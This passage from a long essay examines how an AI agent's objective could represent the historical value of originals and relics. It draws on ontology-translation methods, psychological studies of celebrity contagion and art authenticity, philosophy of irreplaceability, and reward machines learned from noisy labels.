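|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both inherit | 100 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Neither inherits | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A share each | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Closest continuer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

If both pieces inherit, the museum's total doubles, so an agent that maximises it will cut the sash. Ten rounds of cutting every piece would turn one sash into 1,024 relics worth 102,400 in total. The rule also conflicts with identity if "inherits" means "is the same sash". If $L$ and $R$ are both the old sash, then $L$ is $R$, but one can burn while the other survives.

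Letting neither $L$ nor $R$ inherit is consistent with identity, because both are new objects. But it removes 100 units of value even though every old thread still exists, and it gives the agent no reason to carry either half out of a fire. If $R$'s half had been destroyed during the cutting, $L$ would have been a badly damaged original and presumably worth something. Parfit's argument about the second success applies directly.

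Dividing the value into shares keeps the total at 100, so the agent gains nothing by cutting the sash and loses 50 if one half burns. But shares fit badly with identity, which doesn't come in halves, and they require a way to measure each share. For the two Ships of Theseus, someone would have to decide how much continuous use counts against original timber. Shares also keep the total constant when it should fall. If someone reduces the sash to single threads, the threads are still worth 100 in total, whether or not anyone values a single thread.

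The closest-continuer rule comes from Robert Nozick. As Labukt describes it, a person should direct self-interested concern mainly at whoever continues him or her most closely. A replica deserves only some concern while the original person lives, but all of it once the original has died, because the replica is then the closest continuer. $L$ and $R$ are tied, so neither is closest and both are worth 0. One extra old thread in $L$ would make $L$ worth 100. The agent can therefore gain 100 by burning $R$ or pulling a thread out of it.

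Labukt objects to making the value of one thing depend on whether another survives. In his example, a demon scans you and assembles a replica, and the scan will kill you in about a week. The demon plans to torture the replica for a day in two weeks' time, but offers to do it in two days instead if you accept two hours of torture now. Under Nozick's rule you should agree, because the replica would then suffer while you are still alive, when its pain counts for less. Labukt thinks agreeing would be absurd. The consequence is worse in the museum. If a perfect replica counts as a continuer at all, burning the original gives the replica full value, so the agent loses nothing by making the swap. A museum that used the rule would first have to exclude copies as continuers.

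Parfit's conclusion suggests a fifth option, which is to separate ancestry from value. The agent records that $L$ and $R$ both descend from the old sash, which is possible even though they can't both be identical to it. The utility function then values the surviving pieces together, for example at 100 for both halves and 90 for either one alone. Cutting the sash gains nothing, and saving one half from a fire is worth a great deal. Planning becomes harder because total value is no longer a sum over objects, and someone still has to choose the value of a single half.

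### De Blanc's translation between ontologies

These rules apply when the agent's model already describes the division. When the whole model changes, the agent needs a way to translate its utility function into the new model. De Blanc gives a method for models with finitely many hidden states. In each model, a table $T^x$ gives the probability of moving from one state to another under action $x$, and a table $A$ gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The old model $O_0$ and the new model $O_1$ have the same actions and possible readings.

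The translation is a function $\phi$ that takes each new state to a probability distribution over old states. A new state's utility is the average of the old utilities under that distribution:

$$U_1(s) = \sum_{s'} \phi(s' \mid s)\, U_0(s').$$

To find $\phi$, de Blanc also defines a function from old states to new ones. He calls it $\phi^{-1}$, although it need not be a true inverse. The two should let each model stand in for the other. To predict with the new model, for example, the agent should be able to translate its state into the old one, apply the action there, translate back and get nearly the same answer. He chooses the pair that minimises the total error

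$$\sum_x \Big[ D\big(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1} T_0^x \phi\big) + D\big(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi\, T_1^x \phi^{-1}\big) \Big] + D\big(A_1 \,\|\, A_0 \phi\big) + D\big(A_0 \,\|\, A_1 \phi^{-1}\big).$$

Here $D$ is the sum, over all starting states, of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. If the true outcome is certain, the divergence is $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability the approximation assigns to that outcome.

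De Blanc tried this on an agent whose goal is to stand at the right end of a corridor. The agent can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It believes that the corridor has four cells, then learns that there are five. A simple search, run ten times from random starting points, found several solutions. The best one maps each end to the same end of the old corridor, the second cell to the old second and the fourth to the old third. It maps the middle cell to the old second or the old third, each with a probability of about one half. The translated utility is 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere, as most people would expect.

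He calls the method ad hoc and too slow for large ontologies, and he leaves continuous models and changes of sensors to others. The corridor is also an easy case in one respect, because the agent values the right end, which exists in both models and has its own sensor reading.

### The same method in the museum

The following calculation applies de Blanc's formula to a case that he doesn't discuss. Let the old model have three states: $s_0$, where the choice is still open; $O$, with utility 1; and $C$, with utility 0. The actions are "keep" and "swap", which have no effect after the first step. The sensors show only whether the choice is still open. The new model has only $s_0$ and the merged state $m$.

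Let $\phi$ take $m$ to $O$ with probability $p$ and to $C$ with probability $1-p$, while $\phi^{-1}$ takes both $O$ and $C$ to $m$. The start states correspond. The sensor readings then match exactly, and the only error comes from using the new model to simulate the old one.

| Old state | Action | True next state | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s_0$ | keep | $O$ | $-\ln p$ |
| $s_0$ | swap | $C$ | $-\ln(1-p)$ |
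| $O$ | keep or swap | $O$ | $-2\ln p$ |
| $C$ | keep or swap | $C$ | $-2\ln(1-p)$ |

The total is

$$3\big(-\ln p - \ln(1-p)\big),$$

which is smallest at $p = ½$, where it equals about 4.16. The merged state gets a utility of ½, and so do both histories. Baisero and Amato's least-squares fit gave the same number, and the agent will again swap for any small gain.

The ½ isn't based on any evidence about the sheet, even though it looks like a probability that the sheet is original. It changes when the agent's buttons change. If "swap" still works after the first step, taking $O$ to $C$, the total becomes $-2\ln p - 4\ln(1-p)$ and the best $p$ is ⅓. If instead the agent has a second button that does what "swap" did in the first version, the best $p$ is 4/9. An agent that kept the original, and remembers doing so, gets the same values, because De Blanc requires $\phi$ to depend only on the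 structure of the two models, and the input to $\phi$ is a state.

A designer could at least detect the loss. De Blanc notes that in the corridor, translating an old state into the new model and back nearly recovers it. Each old cell returns to itself with a probability of at least 0.85. In the museum, $O$ comes back as $O$ only half the time, and $C$ produces the same mixture. An agent could run this check on every pair of old states with different utilities and stop for instructions if a pair fails, which makes the coin-collecting robot's crash seem like a reasonable design.

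A different choice of $\phi$ wouldn't help, because any function of the new state has the same limit. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) assumes that a linear map $\Psi$ can turn an AI model's features $\hat\lambda$ into the human's features $\lambda$, so that $\Psi \circ \hat\lambda = \lambda$. No such map exists, linear or not, if the original and the replica have the same features in the model but different features in the human's ontology.

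### Carrying the history across

The translation needs more than the new state as input. In de Blanc's set-up, the agent's actions and sensor readings keep their meaning when the model changes, so a log $h$ of them is readable under both models. The agent can keep the old model as an interpreter and use it to compute Hibbard's model-based utility, which averages the values of the old model's possible histories, weighted by their probabilities given $h$. The old model assigns probability 1 to $O$ after "keep" and to $C$ after "swap", so the utilities are 1 and 0 again. The agent can use the new model for prediction, provided that the model's forecasts include the log. For exchanges that the log doesn't show, such as the cleaner's, the old model supplies only its prior. Where several archives recorded the exchange independently, the new model should contain a counterpart of the distinction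 between $O$ and $C$ anyway, by Wentworth and Lorell's theorem on natural latents.

This works only as long as the old model assigns the log a nonzero probability. The agent replaced that model because something was wrong with it, so the log may record events it rules out. If the old model has no way for a sash to become two sashes, for example, a log that describes the cutting may have a probability of zero, and the average is then undefined.

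For such cases the designer needs a translation for objects as well as histories. It has to specify which events in the new model make up an old object's history, much as Goyal joins flashes into tracks, and which kinds of causal link can connect one event to the next. It also needs a rule for objects that split or merge. Under the share rule, this could be a table of weights $w_{ij}$, the part of object $i$'s standing that passes to successor $j$, with each object's weights adding up to at most 1 so that nothing gains value by splitting. Finally, the translation has to handle Lowe's electrons, where the new theory implies that there is no fact about which later electron is the earlier one. Giving such cases a probability of ½ would treat the answer as unknown when there isn't one.

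Perhaps no translation of this sort is principled. *Ontological Crisis in Humans* raises this worry about people's own values. It suggests that evolution gave people a hodgepodge of everyday models, and that any way of carrying values out of them may seem arbitrary. The 90 for half a sash is arbitrary in this way, at least until somebody asks the visitors what they came to see.

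## What people value in originals and relics

Psychologists have asked people what they value in an original, often by having them compare it with a perfect copy from an imaginary machine. Bruce Hood and Paul Bloom showed children aged 3 to 6 a machine that seemed to copy objects but was actually a conjurer's cabinet, according to the University of Bristol's *Why children love their security blankets*. Their paper *Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates* (2008) reports that children were less willing to accept an identical replacement for an attachment object, such as the blanket they slept with, than for a favourite toy. In a second study, children often valued something that had belonged to Queen Elizabeth II more than an identical copy. They showed no such preference for another kind of valuable object, so they weren't simply suspicious of copies. Familiarity can't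 explain the result either, because they hadn't grown up with the Queen's belongings.

People seem to treat more kinds of objects this way as they get older. In *Developmental Changes in Judgments of Authentic Objects*, Frazier and Gelman (2009) showed 112 children, from preschool to fourth grade, and 119 college students pairs of photographs of an authentic object and an ordinary one. Participants chose which object belonged in a museum and which they would like to have. Preschoolers chose the authentic object for the museum only when it had a famous association, while older participants also chose other kinds of authentic objects. Part of this change may come from learning what museums collect.

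### Originals and copies in two countries

*Individualism and the Extended-Self* (Gjersoe, Newman and colleagues, 2014) compared 241 adults in the United States and India, recruited through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person read about a machine that had duplicated one object: a painting by a famous artist, a sweater that had belonged to President Kennedy, a dinosaur bone or a moon rock. They then rated the original and the duplicate on price, how much they would like to own each, and whether each belonged in a museum. The table gives the average of the three ratings on a scale from 0 to 100.

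| Object | US: original | US: copy | US: gap | India: original | India: copy | India: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painting | 75.8 | 38.5 | 37.3 | 69.9 | 57.0 | 12.9 |
| Sweater | 78.5 | 28.6 | 49.9 | 59.9 | 49.1 | 10.8 |
| Dinosaur bone | 83.6 | 43.9 | 39.6 | 73.0 | 45.0 | 28.0 |
| Moon rock | 79.8 | 49.0 | 30.8 | 76.0 | 44.0 | 32.0 |

The gap in value between the original and the copy was much larger among Americans than Indians for the painting and the sweater, and the Indian gap for the sweater could have been due to chance. The two countries didn't differ reliably on the bone or the moon rock. Gjersoe and colleagues repeated the experiment with 609 people, asking only about price. They changed the sweater's owner to each respondent's favourite living celebrity, in case Kennedy meant little to people in India. Indian respondents now clearly valued the original sweater more than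 the copy, but the gap was still larger in the United States.

Gjersoe and colleagues conclude that individualistic cultures place more value on objects connected with particular people. The results fit that conclusion, but they compared only two countries and didn't measure how individualistic their respondents were. The cultural difference makes it hard to give a relic a single value, and so do the ratings of the copies, which run from 29 to 57. In the museum example, a replica is worth 0, but few of these respondents would have rated one that low.

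### Physical contact and resale value

One explanation for these gaps is contagion, the belief that a person leaves some immaterial essence in an object by touching it. *Celebrity Contagion and the Value of Objects* (Newman, Diesendruck and Bloom, 2011) tested this explanation against two others: that the object reminds people of its owner, and that people expect to resell it at a profit.

In their first experiment, 245 people (217 after exclusions) each named a living person who was very moral, very immoral or a mixture of both. Some had to name a celebrity and others somebody they knew. They then imagined owning that person's sweater, watch and gloves, and answered questions on a scale from 1 to 9. Chan, Jin and colleagues later calculated the effect sizes from the published statistics in *Revisiting celebrity contagion and the value of objects*, using η², which is roughly the share of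 the variation in answers that a factor accounts for.

| What people rated | Effect of fame | Effect of moral character |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting to own, buy or keep the item | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Wanting physical contact | none reported | 0.39 |
| Expecting others to pay or be impressed | 0.61 | none reported |

Participants wanted the belongings of good people more than those of famous people, and their wish for contact followed the same pattern. But they reported that wish by rating how much they would like to hug the person or shake hands, and how much they would like to hold the item. People generally want to hug those they like and hold things they want, so these ratings may measure liking as much as any belief about essences.

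The second experiment is better evidence because it varied the amount of contact. The 455 participants named a celebrity they admired or despised and rated their willingness to buy that person's sweater, before and after learning something new about it. According to ScienceBlog's *George Clooney or Saddam Hussein*, they learned that the sweater had been sterilised or that it could not be resold. Chan and colleagues, who obtained the original materials from Newman, instead say that the sweater was either a favourite or had never left its box, and that demand for the celebrity's belongings was either high or low.

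When people admired the owner, they were more willing to buy the owner's favourite sweater than an unopened one (η² = 0.13). When they despised the owner, they preferred the unopened one, but the effect was only 0.02, with a confidence interval starting at zero. News of high demand made people more willing to buy in both cases, especially when they despised the owner (0.16, against 0.06 for an admired one). So people who buy a dictator's sweater may well be thinking about resale, while fans seem to want something the star has worn.

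Data from real auctions also support this. In *Physical contact influences how much people pay at celebrity auctions* (2014), Newman and Bloom studied three estate sales. Items that people thought had had more contact with their owner drew higher final bids if the owner was well liked, like Kennedy, and lower bids if the owner was disliked, like the fraudster Bernard Madoff. Things that people handle a lot may also be more personal or evocative, so this correlation alone doesn't show that contact raised the price. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the pattern disappeared for items above $10,000, which were mostly jewellery. Buyers at that level may care more about resale value or the jewels themselves.

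Newman and Bloom also asked 435 people to bid on an imaginary sweater. Bidders would pay substantially less for a liked celebrity's sweater if it had been sterilised, and more for a disliked celebrity's. Sterilising a sweater doesn't change who wore it, so an objective based only on past ownership would miss part of what these bidders wanted. An objective that stored a fixed value for "worn by a celebrity" would become outdated if the celebrity fell into disgrace.

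People treat the supposed essence in some ways like a residue. *Transforming Celebrity Objects* found that people thought a celebrity's belonging kept its extra worth after repairs or alterations only if it still consisted of parts or material the celebrity had touched. They didn't think new parts picked up the essence from old ones. Replacing a relic's worn sleeve would then reduce its worth more than patching a lining the owner never touched. People also limit what they think contact can transfer. PsyPost's *People generally do not believe in ability contagion* covers research in which most people doubted that Serena Williams's racquet would make somebody a better tennis player.

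Touch may not be necessary. Chan and colleagues cite the Beatles' *White Album*, which has about three million original copies. Those with low serial numbers sell for more, and earlier researchers explained this by their being closer in time to the record's origin. Chan and colleagues plan to repeat the core of the 2011 study with 1,200 Americans, and to ask whether people would like to meet the celebrity by video call, which involves no touch. They knew of no published direct replication. Chambers (2025), in *Does a "contagion effect" explain high valuation of celebrity items?*, announced in May 2025 that their plan had been accepted, before they had collected any data. Until there are results, the evidence for contagion comes largely from a small group of researchers who often work together.

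### The creative act

An artwork differs from a celebrity's sweater because the artist did more than touch it. In *Art and authenticity* (2012), Newman and Bloom report five experiments on why people value original art more than identical duplicates. They compared two explanations, contagion from the artist's touch and the value of the work as a unique creative performance. One experiment used two very similar landscape paintings. Some participants learned that the second artist had seen the first painting and decided to make one like it. If people then value the second painting less, the reason has to be how it was made, because both artists touched their own canvases.

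Newman and Bloom conclude that both explanations are partly right. *The Vanity of Small Differences* recounts that the amount of contact with the artist mattered much more when there was one original than when there were 100.

People sometimes distinguish between an exact replica by the original artist and one by somebody else. *Study finds 'magical contagion' spreads creator's essence to pieces, adding value* (2014) describes work by Newman, Daniel Bartels and Rosanna Smith, who argue that people think of an artwork as an extension of its creator, more like a person than like a hammer. A second copy of sheet A in Ada's hand would then be worth more than Cleo's copy, but the field for copies in the museum's records has the same entry for both.

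*Beyond ethics and aesthetics* (2026) applies both explanations to images made by AI. It argues that these images lose value because viewers find no trace in them of an artist's body, effort or intention. The objection is entirely to the images' history, so it can apply even to images that look excellent.

### Events, places and stories

In the study by Gjersoe and colleagues, the gaps for the moon rock and the dinosaur bone ran from 28 to 40 points. An artist's work or a celebrity's touch can't explain why people prefer a real moon rock. People appear to value a link with a distant place or time for its own sake, or at least for what it makes them think about.

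The link can even be fictional. *Curious afterlives* describes a project in which Glenn and Walker bought ornaments and toys, mostly for a dollar or two, and gave each to an author, who wrote a short story about it. They auctioned the objects with the stories, and prices rose by an average of 2,700%, although anyone could read the stories for free. A similar object would not have fetched the same price, because the story was about the one being sold. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the story, since the authors had handled the objects and the proceeds went to charity. Still, it suggests that an object can acquire a valuable history years after it was made.

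In *Science museum educators' views on object-based learning*, some educators said that a replica could become authentic by belonging to a famous person. Three-quarters of those interviewed had at first doubted that a famous owner makes an object authentic. Most of them thought authenticity came from nature, a view that fits fossils better than signed documents.

People may also distinguish between kinds of copy. A thought experiment from the Oxford Uehiro Centre compares three identical cities: one medieval, one bombed in the Second World War and rebuilt with the original materials, and one a new imitation. The writer guesses that most people would prefer to live in the first, and would strongly prefer the second to the third. His only evidence is that most of the people he asked agreed. If he is right, a rebuilt original keeps some of its worth, perhaps because of its materials or because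 its destruction and rebuilding are now part of its history.

### Which arts can be forged

Philosophers have also asked what people have reason to value, as well as what they do value. For copies, the answer depends partly on the kind of work. Nelson Goodman, in *Languages of Art* (1968), called painting an autographic art, because even the most exact copy of a painting is not the painting. He called literature allographic, because any copy with the right words in the right order is a genuine instance of the work. An autographic work can have several originals, since every print from an etcher's own plate is genuine.

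The museum's signed document falls under both headings. Any accurate transcription preserves its text, so an agent that had to preserve only the wording could replace the signed sheet with a copy without loss. If the agent also had to preserve the original, no copy would do, because only the signed sheet has the right history.

According to Matthes (2013) in *History, Value, and Irreplaceability*, Goodman argues that this history matters because knowing which painting is authentic affects how people look at it, even if they can't yet see any difference. This argument helps with real forgeries, which experts often learn to spot, but less with a perfect replica, which no amount of practice will reveal. By contrast, *Seeing a Work of Art Indirectly* reports Gregory Currie's view that two paintings differ in an aesthetically relevant way if and only if people can perceive a difference. On his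 view, the museum's two sheets are aesthetically equal. The visitors could accept that and still object to the swap, because they didn't come to see what the handwriting looks like.

### Cohen's eraser

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen kept the same eraser throughout his academic career. He wrote that he would hate to lose it even if he could replace it with one of the same worn shape and dingy colour: "I want my eraser, with its history." He called this personal valuing, because it depends on his relation to the eraser.

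Cohen also defended what he called particular valuing, which means valuing an existing thing as the particular thing it is, and not merely for the amount of value it contains. If somebody finished a good painting five minutes ago, Cohen thought there was a reason not to scrape off the paint and make a better one. Other considerations can outweigh that reason, but a person may still regret the loss. For the museum, particular valuing supports a bias against destroying the original, regardless of who signed it. It would also protect the replica, once it existed, if the replica had any beauty of its own.

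Matthes thinks particular value explains too little. Cohen grants it only to things with intrinsic value, which excludes umbrellas, but an umbrella is just as much a particular thing as a painting. Some beautiful things are also replaceable. If a child steals a handful of wild flowers from you, you can pick another handful from the same field and lose nothing that matters. And some of the best examples of irreplaceable things, such as a bracelet from a friend, may have no intrinsic value.

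In Shelly Kagan's discussion of Lincoln's pen, an object's value can depend on its relations to other things. He also suggests that uniqueness may enhance the value only of things that are valuable for some other reason. If so, a designer shouldn't add a bonus for uniqueness alone, because every scribble in the museum's wastepaper basket has a unique history and would earn it.

### Historical value without irreplaceability

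Matthes argues that an object valued for its history need not be irreplaceable, though most people would say it is. He calls an object meaningfully irreplaceable if and only if no substitute would be valuable in the same way. Suppose a collector wants a guitar that Jimi Hendrix played. Any of Hendrix's guitars will do, so none of them is irreplaceable for her, even though she cares only about their history. If she wants the guitar he played at Woodstock, and there was only one, no other guitar will do. Whether a guitar is irreplaceable for her therefore depends on what she has reason to value, and not only on the guitar's history.

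He also gives the example of a ring that belonged to your grandfather and suddenly divides into two rings with the same history. Either could replace the other, but you would presumably still value them for having been his, so an object doesn't have to be irreplaceable to have historical value. Being irreplaceable isn't sufficient either. If only one umbrella were left in the world and nobody could make another, it would be irreplaceable, but people would value it for keeping off the rain.

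Some readers may not share his intuition about the ring, since it requires both halves to inherit the full history. The guitar example supports the same point without strange physics. It also shows why an agent needs to judge whether one object can replace another separately from whether destroying either does harm. The agent may accept one Hendrix guitar in exchange for another, but it shouldn't conclude that burning one is harmless. Matthes makes the same distinction with two Warhol prints from one series, which might be perfect substitutes even though throwing either on a bonfire would be very bad.

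He argues that historical objects instead offer a connection with the past that people can't get in any other way. Nobody can visit eighteenth-century America, but the desk at which Jefferson drafted the Declaration of Independence was there. In *Engaging with the Past* (2013), Matthes further concludes that the reasons for preserving such things come from the reasons people have to engage with them, so there would be no reason to preserve even the *Mona Lisa* if nobody could ever engage with it. An agent that sealed the signed document in a vault forever would defeat the purpose of keeping it.

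### Whether the attachment is a mistake

One could argue from the contagion experiments that the extra value people place on relics rests on an error. People pay extra for Kennedy's sweater because they feel that it contains something of Kennedy, which it doesn't, so a designer who writes that extra value into an agent's objective is preserving a superstition. The best evidence for this is that people value the sweater less after it has been sterilised, which should make no difference if they valued only the fact that Kennedy wore it.

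Some of those bidders may have wanted ordinary physical traces, which cleaning removes. Contagion also doesn't explain why people value dinosaur bones, and it has trouble explaining the difference between countries. Gjersoe and colleagues cite studies in which people in India worried about contamination more than Americans did, or about a wider range of things. If belief in contagion were the whole explanation, Indians should have paid more for the original sweater, but they paid less.

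Newman doesn't draw the debunking conclusion. According to Pacific Standard's *Why Original Artworks Move Us More Than Reproductions*, he stresses that his results concern what people think makes originals valuable, not what does. People can value something for a bad reason even when there is also a good reason to value it. Matthes offers a possible good reason, because the connection he describes requires no essence, and someone who is excited to see Jefferson's desk isn't mistaken about where it has been.

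A reader's comment under the three-cities post suggests that people want to know where things come from because it is usually useful, and that they keep wanting to know even when it no longer is. That explanation doesn't show that an object's origin is not worth caring about. People may also have come to enjoy food because eating kept them alive, and few would say this makes enjoying a meal a mistake.

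Adler (2023), a legal scholar, makes a different criticism, arguing that the art market's "norm of authenticity" is often arbitrary and amounts to a fiction that everyone has agreed on. This is a strong reason against using prices to measure historical value or treating the market's label "authentic" as a fact about the object. But whether Vermeer painted a given canvas is still a historical fact that doesn't depend on the label.

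A museum could ask visitors how much they value an original, tell them that no essence passes into objects, and then ask again. The second answers would leave out the part of their attachment that rests on that mistake, so they would be a better target for an agent's objective than the first.

### The relations that seem to matter

The table below lists the historical relations that these experiments and arguments raise. Its claims about culture are based only on the comparison between the United States and India. Several other entries are inferences from single examples.

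| Relation | Yes-or-no or in degrees | Dependence on culture | Dependence on later events |
|---|---|---|---|
| A particular person made it | Yes-or-no; degrees if others helped | Larger premium in the US (painting) | The maker's reputation may change |
| It is an original, not a copy | Usually yes-or-no; serial numbers add degrees | Not compared | None, though a copy can gain value in other ways |
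| A particular person touched or wore it | Degrees | Larger premium in the US (sweater) | Cleaning reduces it; a scandal can reverse it |
| It belonged to the person who values it, or to their family | Yes-or-no; attachment comes in degrees | Not compared; varies from person to person | Each new owner can form an attachment |
| It was present at an important event | Yes-or-no | Probably, since groups remember different events | People may reassess the event |
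| It comes from a distant place or time | Yes-or-no for place; degrees for age | No reliable difference found | Age increases |
| It still consists of the original material | Degrees | Not compared | Repairs reduce it |
| Few other objects share its relevant history | Degrees, by number | Not compared | Rises when the others are lost |
| People tell a story about this particular object | Yes-or-no; fame comes in degrees | Probably, since stories differ | Can begin long after the object was made |

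## Whether the methods scale to authenticity

The nine historical relations that seem to matter to people are easy to list, but to include them in an agent's objective, a designer has to turn them into events, records and numbers. The example of a hypothetical violin shows how many decisions that takes.

### One violin in full

The violin's history has five events:

- 1720: A celebrated maker builds it.
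- 1931: A famous soloist buys it and plays it for twenty years.
- 1960: A restorer replaces a quarter of the belly, the front plate of the body.
- 1970: An unknown student tries it in a shop for ten minutes.
- 1990: The student becomes famous.

The museum's record contains the maker, the share $m$ of original material, and the number of minutes $\tau_p$ for which each person $p$ has played the violin. One possible value at time $t$ is

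$$V_t = m_t\Big(50 + \sum_p F_p(t)\,\frac{\tau_p}{\tau_p + k}\Big).$$

The 50 is the maker's contribution. $F_p(t)$ is player $p$'s fame, which is always 40 for the soloist and rises from 0 to 40 in 1990 for the student. The constant $k$ is the number of minutes a player must play to add half of their full contribution. The soloist played so long that she adds almost exactly 40 for any sensible $k$.

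The designer has to make three judgements to use this formula. The first is how much the restoration matters. Suppose the belly is a fifth of the violin by weight but accounts for half of its sound. Replacing a quarter of the belly leaves $m$ at 0.95 if the loss is measured by weight and 0.875 if it is measured by sound. The second is how much brief contact counts. The auction studies suggest that more contact adds more value, but they don't give a value for $k$. With $k = 60$, the student's ten minutes add 5.7 before the adjustment for restoration, and with $k = 1$ they add 36.4. The third is whether her later fame can change the value of something she did in 1970. The table gives the violin's value today under each combination.

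| | Later fame ignored | Later fame counts, $k = 60$ | Later fame counts, $k = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material counts by weight | 85.5 | 90.9 | 120.0 |
| Material counts by sound | 78.8 | 83.8 | 110.6 |

When a fire forces the agent to choose between the violin and a painting worth 100, it should save the violin only if the last column is right. The list of events doesn't determine which column is right.

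A museum that wants a yes-or-no answer can use a reward machine with two states. The violin starts in "authentic", where the agent earns 1 per step. The event "heavy restoration" moves it permanently to "compromised", where the agent earns 0. This machine is easy to write because the labelling function has to make the difficult decision of whether the repair of 1960 was heavy. A designer could even define a single event called "no longer authentic", and the machine would be correct, but it wouldn't help anyone who didn't already know what authenticity was.

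Plainer events make labelling easier but require a larger machine. If the event is "one gram of original wood removed", a scale can supply the labels, but a machine for a 400-gram violin needs up to 401 states. The designer still has to use judgement, but in choosing a reward for each state rather than in labelling events. Labels also describe only one step at a time. If a "heavy" repair is one that replaces more than 20% of the material at once, ten repairs that each replace a random 5% remove about 40% of the original material without triggering the event.

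### Learning labels from rewards

An agent may know the rule for a task without being able to recognise the things the rule mentions. *Neural Reward Machines* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2024) studies this case in a small grid world based on Minecraft. The agent knows, for example, that it has to visit the pickaxe, the lava and the door in any order. But it sees only its coordinates or an image of the grid, so it has to work out from its rewards which observations correspond to which items.

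A neural network assigns each observation a probability $p_t(i)$ for each symbol $i$, such as "pickaxe". The agent then updates a vector $q_t$ of probabilities for the machine's states,

$$q_t = \sum_i p_t(i)\, q_{t-1} M_i,$$

where the matrix $M_i$ describes how symbol $i$ changes the state. Every part of this calculation is differentiable, so errors in the predicted rewards can train the network. The agents generally earned much more than agents that had a recurrent network and no rule. They came close to agents that had the correct labels from the start, especially when they saw coordinates instead of images.

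But rewards alone may not determine the labels. With five symbols, there are $5^5 = 3{,}125$ ways to map symbols to symbols. On average, 27.3 of these fitted the rule perfectly in one class of tasks and 6 in the other, counting the correct one. In the example above, exchanging "pickaxe" and "lava" leaves every reward unchanged. The three items can be rearranged in 6 ways, and the two symbols that the rule doesn't mention can each map to either of those two, so 24 mappings fit. Similarly, a museum that rewards violins with both a famous maker and a famous player gives the agent no reason to learn which fact is which. If the agent confused them, the mistake would appear only when the museum started to care about makers alone.

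Infrequent rewards make this worse. *DeepDFA* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2026) points out that an agent rewarded only for finishing the task learns nothing about the symbols when it fails, and learns only that the last thing it saw was one of the three items when it succeeds. The paper therefore also uses rewards that rise as the agent gets closer to finishing. An expert's verdict on a violin is like the reward at the end, because it comes after three centuries of events and the expert may not say which of them mattered.

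Their most realistic test used staged surveillance videos in which two actors met, moved together or did neither. There were 8 training sequences and 3 test sequences, and the rule distinguished 32 combinations of what the actors were doing. The method scored 0.85 out of 1 on the test sequences at one learning rate and 0.53 at another. Recognising visible activities that people have already labelled frame by frame is very different from establishing who played a violin in 1970.

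### Labels from language and images

A general-purpose model might recognise events without training on the task. *RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write the reward machine from a description of the task, and a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, to label events. Gemma-4-31B serves as both models. The tasks involve coloured shapes on a grid, coloured boxes and balls in a 3D room, and a simulated robot that handles a drawer, a window, two locks and a cube.

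Writing the machines was the easier part of the task. Given the experts' events, the model wrote a machine equivalent to the experts' version in all 120 attempts, and it did so in 114 of 120 when it also had to choose the events. Parac, Ardon and colleagues trained their agents with the experts' machines, so the training results test only the labels, not the whole process.

The labels were 99.6% accurate on the grid. In the robot scenes, accuracy was 99.3% for "the cube is inside the drawer", 74.6% for "the drawer is open" and 59.0% for "the window is fully open". The window was fully open in 36.1% of the images, so always answering "no" would have been right 63.9% of the time. When the task was to close the drawer and window and lock both, agents succeeded 53% of the time with the model's labels and 97% with the true ones.

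Agents that took the labels at face value succeeded only 16% of the time on that task. The method that did better keeps a probability for each machine state and allows for each label's error rates. Suppose that 5% of a museum's workshop reports describe a heavy restoration, and that the model flags 90% of those and 10% of the rest. A flagged report then has only a 32% chance of describing a heavy restoration. The method also uses physical constraints, such as that nobody can open a locked drawer. Dates could similarly constrain a violin's history, since nobody could have played it after their death.

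Parac, Ardon and colleagues estimate the error rates by comparing the model's labels with the true ones, which the simulator provides. A museum could estimate them for clear events, such as changes of ownership, but it has no simulator to provide the true label for the restoration of 1960. The researchers say the method works best when an event corresponds to something visually unambiguous. A stronger model would probably judge windows better, but no model can tell from a photograph of the violin who once tried it in a shop. It would have to read documents instead, which these experiments didn't test.

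### Learning and running a machine under noise

Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, study the harder problem of learning the reward machine itself from unreliable labels. Their agents fetch coffee and mail in a grid of offices, or touch coloured balls in a required order. The learner weighs how well a machine fits the recorded attempts against how complicated it is, so it doesn't add a state for every sensor error.

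On most tasks, it performed about as well as agents with a handwritten machine. With sensors that were right 80% of the time, agents learned to visit up to three places in order, but performance began to fall at four and dropped drastically at five. Parac and colleagues explain that the chance of recording a successful attempt without errors falls exponentially with the task's length. If a violin's history has 200 entries and each label has an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all 200 are right is 13%.

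States that the machine can never leave are especially vulnerable to false detections. In one test, the handwritten machine did worse than the learned one because the small chance of a false success at each step added up and ended attempts too early. The violin's "compromised" state has the same weakness. If 1% of yearly inspections wrongly report a heavy restoration and the agent accepts every report, there is a 95% chance that after 300 years it will class the violin as compromised even if nobody ever repaired it.

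Keeping probabilities helps, but the method treats every reading as new evidence. In a worked example, an agent that stays in one place is 65% sure it has found the coffee after one reading and 96% sure after three identical readings. Three catalogues that repeat one expert's opinion of a violin would raise an agent's confidence in the same way.

The learner can also leave out events that matter. If the only way to the office is past the coffee machine, it learns a reward machine that requires reaching the office but not getting coffee. Likewise, if every violin in the museum's main hall first passed an expert's examination, the learned reward machine could reward hanging a violin in the hall without requiring the examination.

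The biggest difference from authenticity is that these agents always find out, without error, whether an attempt has succeeded. The learner uses that feedback to notice that its machine is wrong, and nobody can provide it when the object on display is a perfect replica.

### Learning from people's judgements of whole histories

Instead of defining events at all, a museum could ask people to score complete histories and let the agent learn what they value. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, model a judge who carries some hidden information $h$ from one step to the next. The score of a history $\xi$ is

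$$G(\xi) = \sum_t R(s_t, a_t, h_{t+1}), \qquad h_{t+1} = \delta(h_t, s_t, a_t).$$

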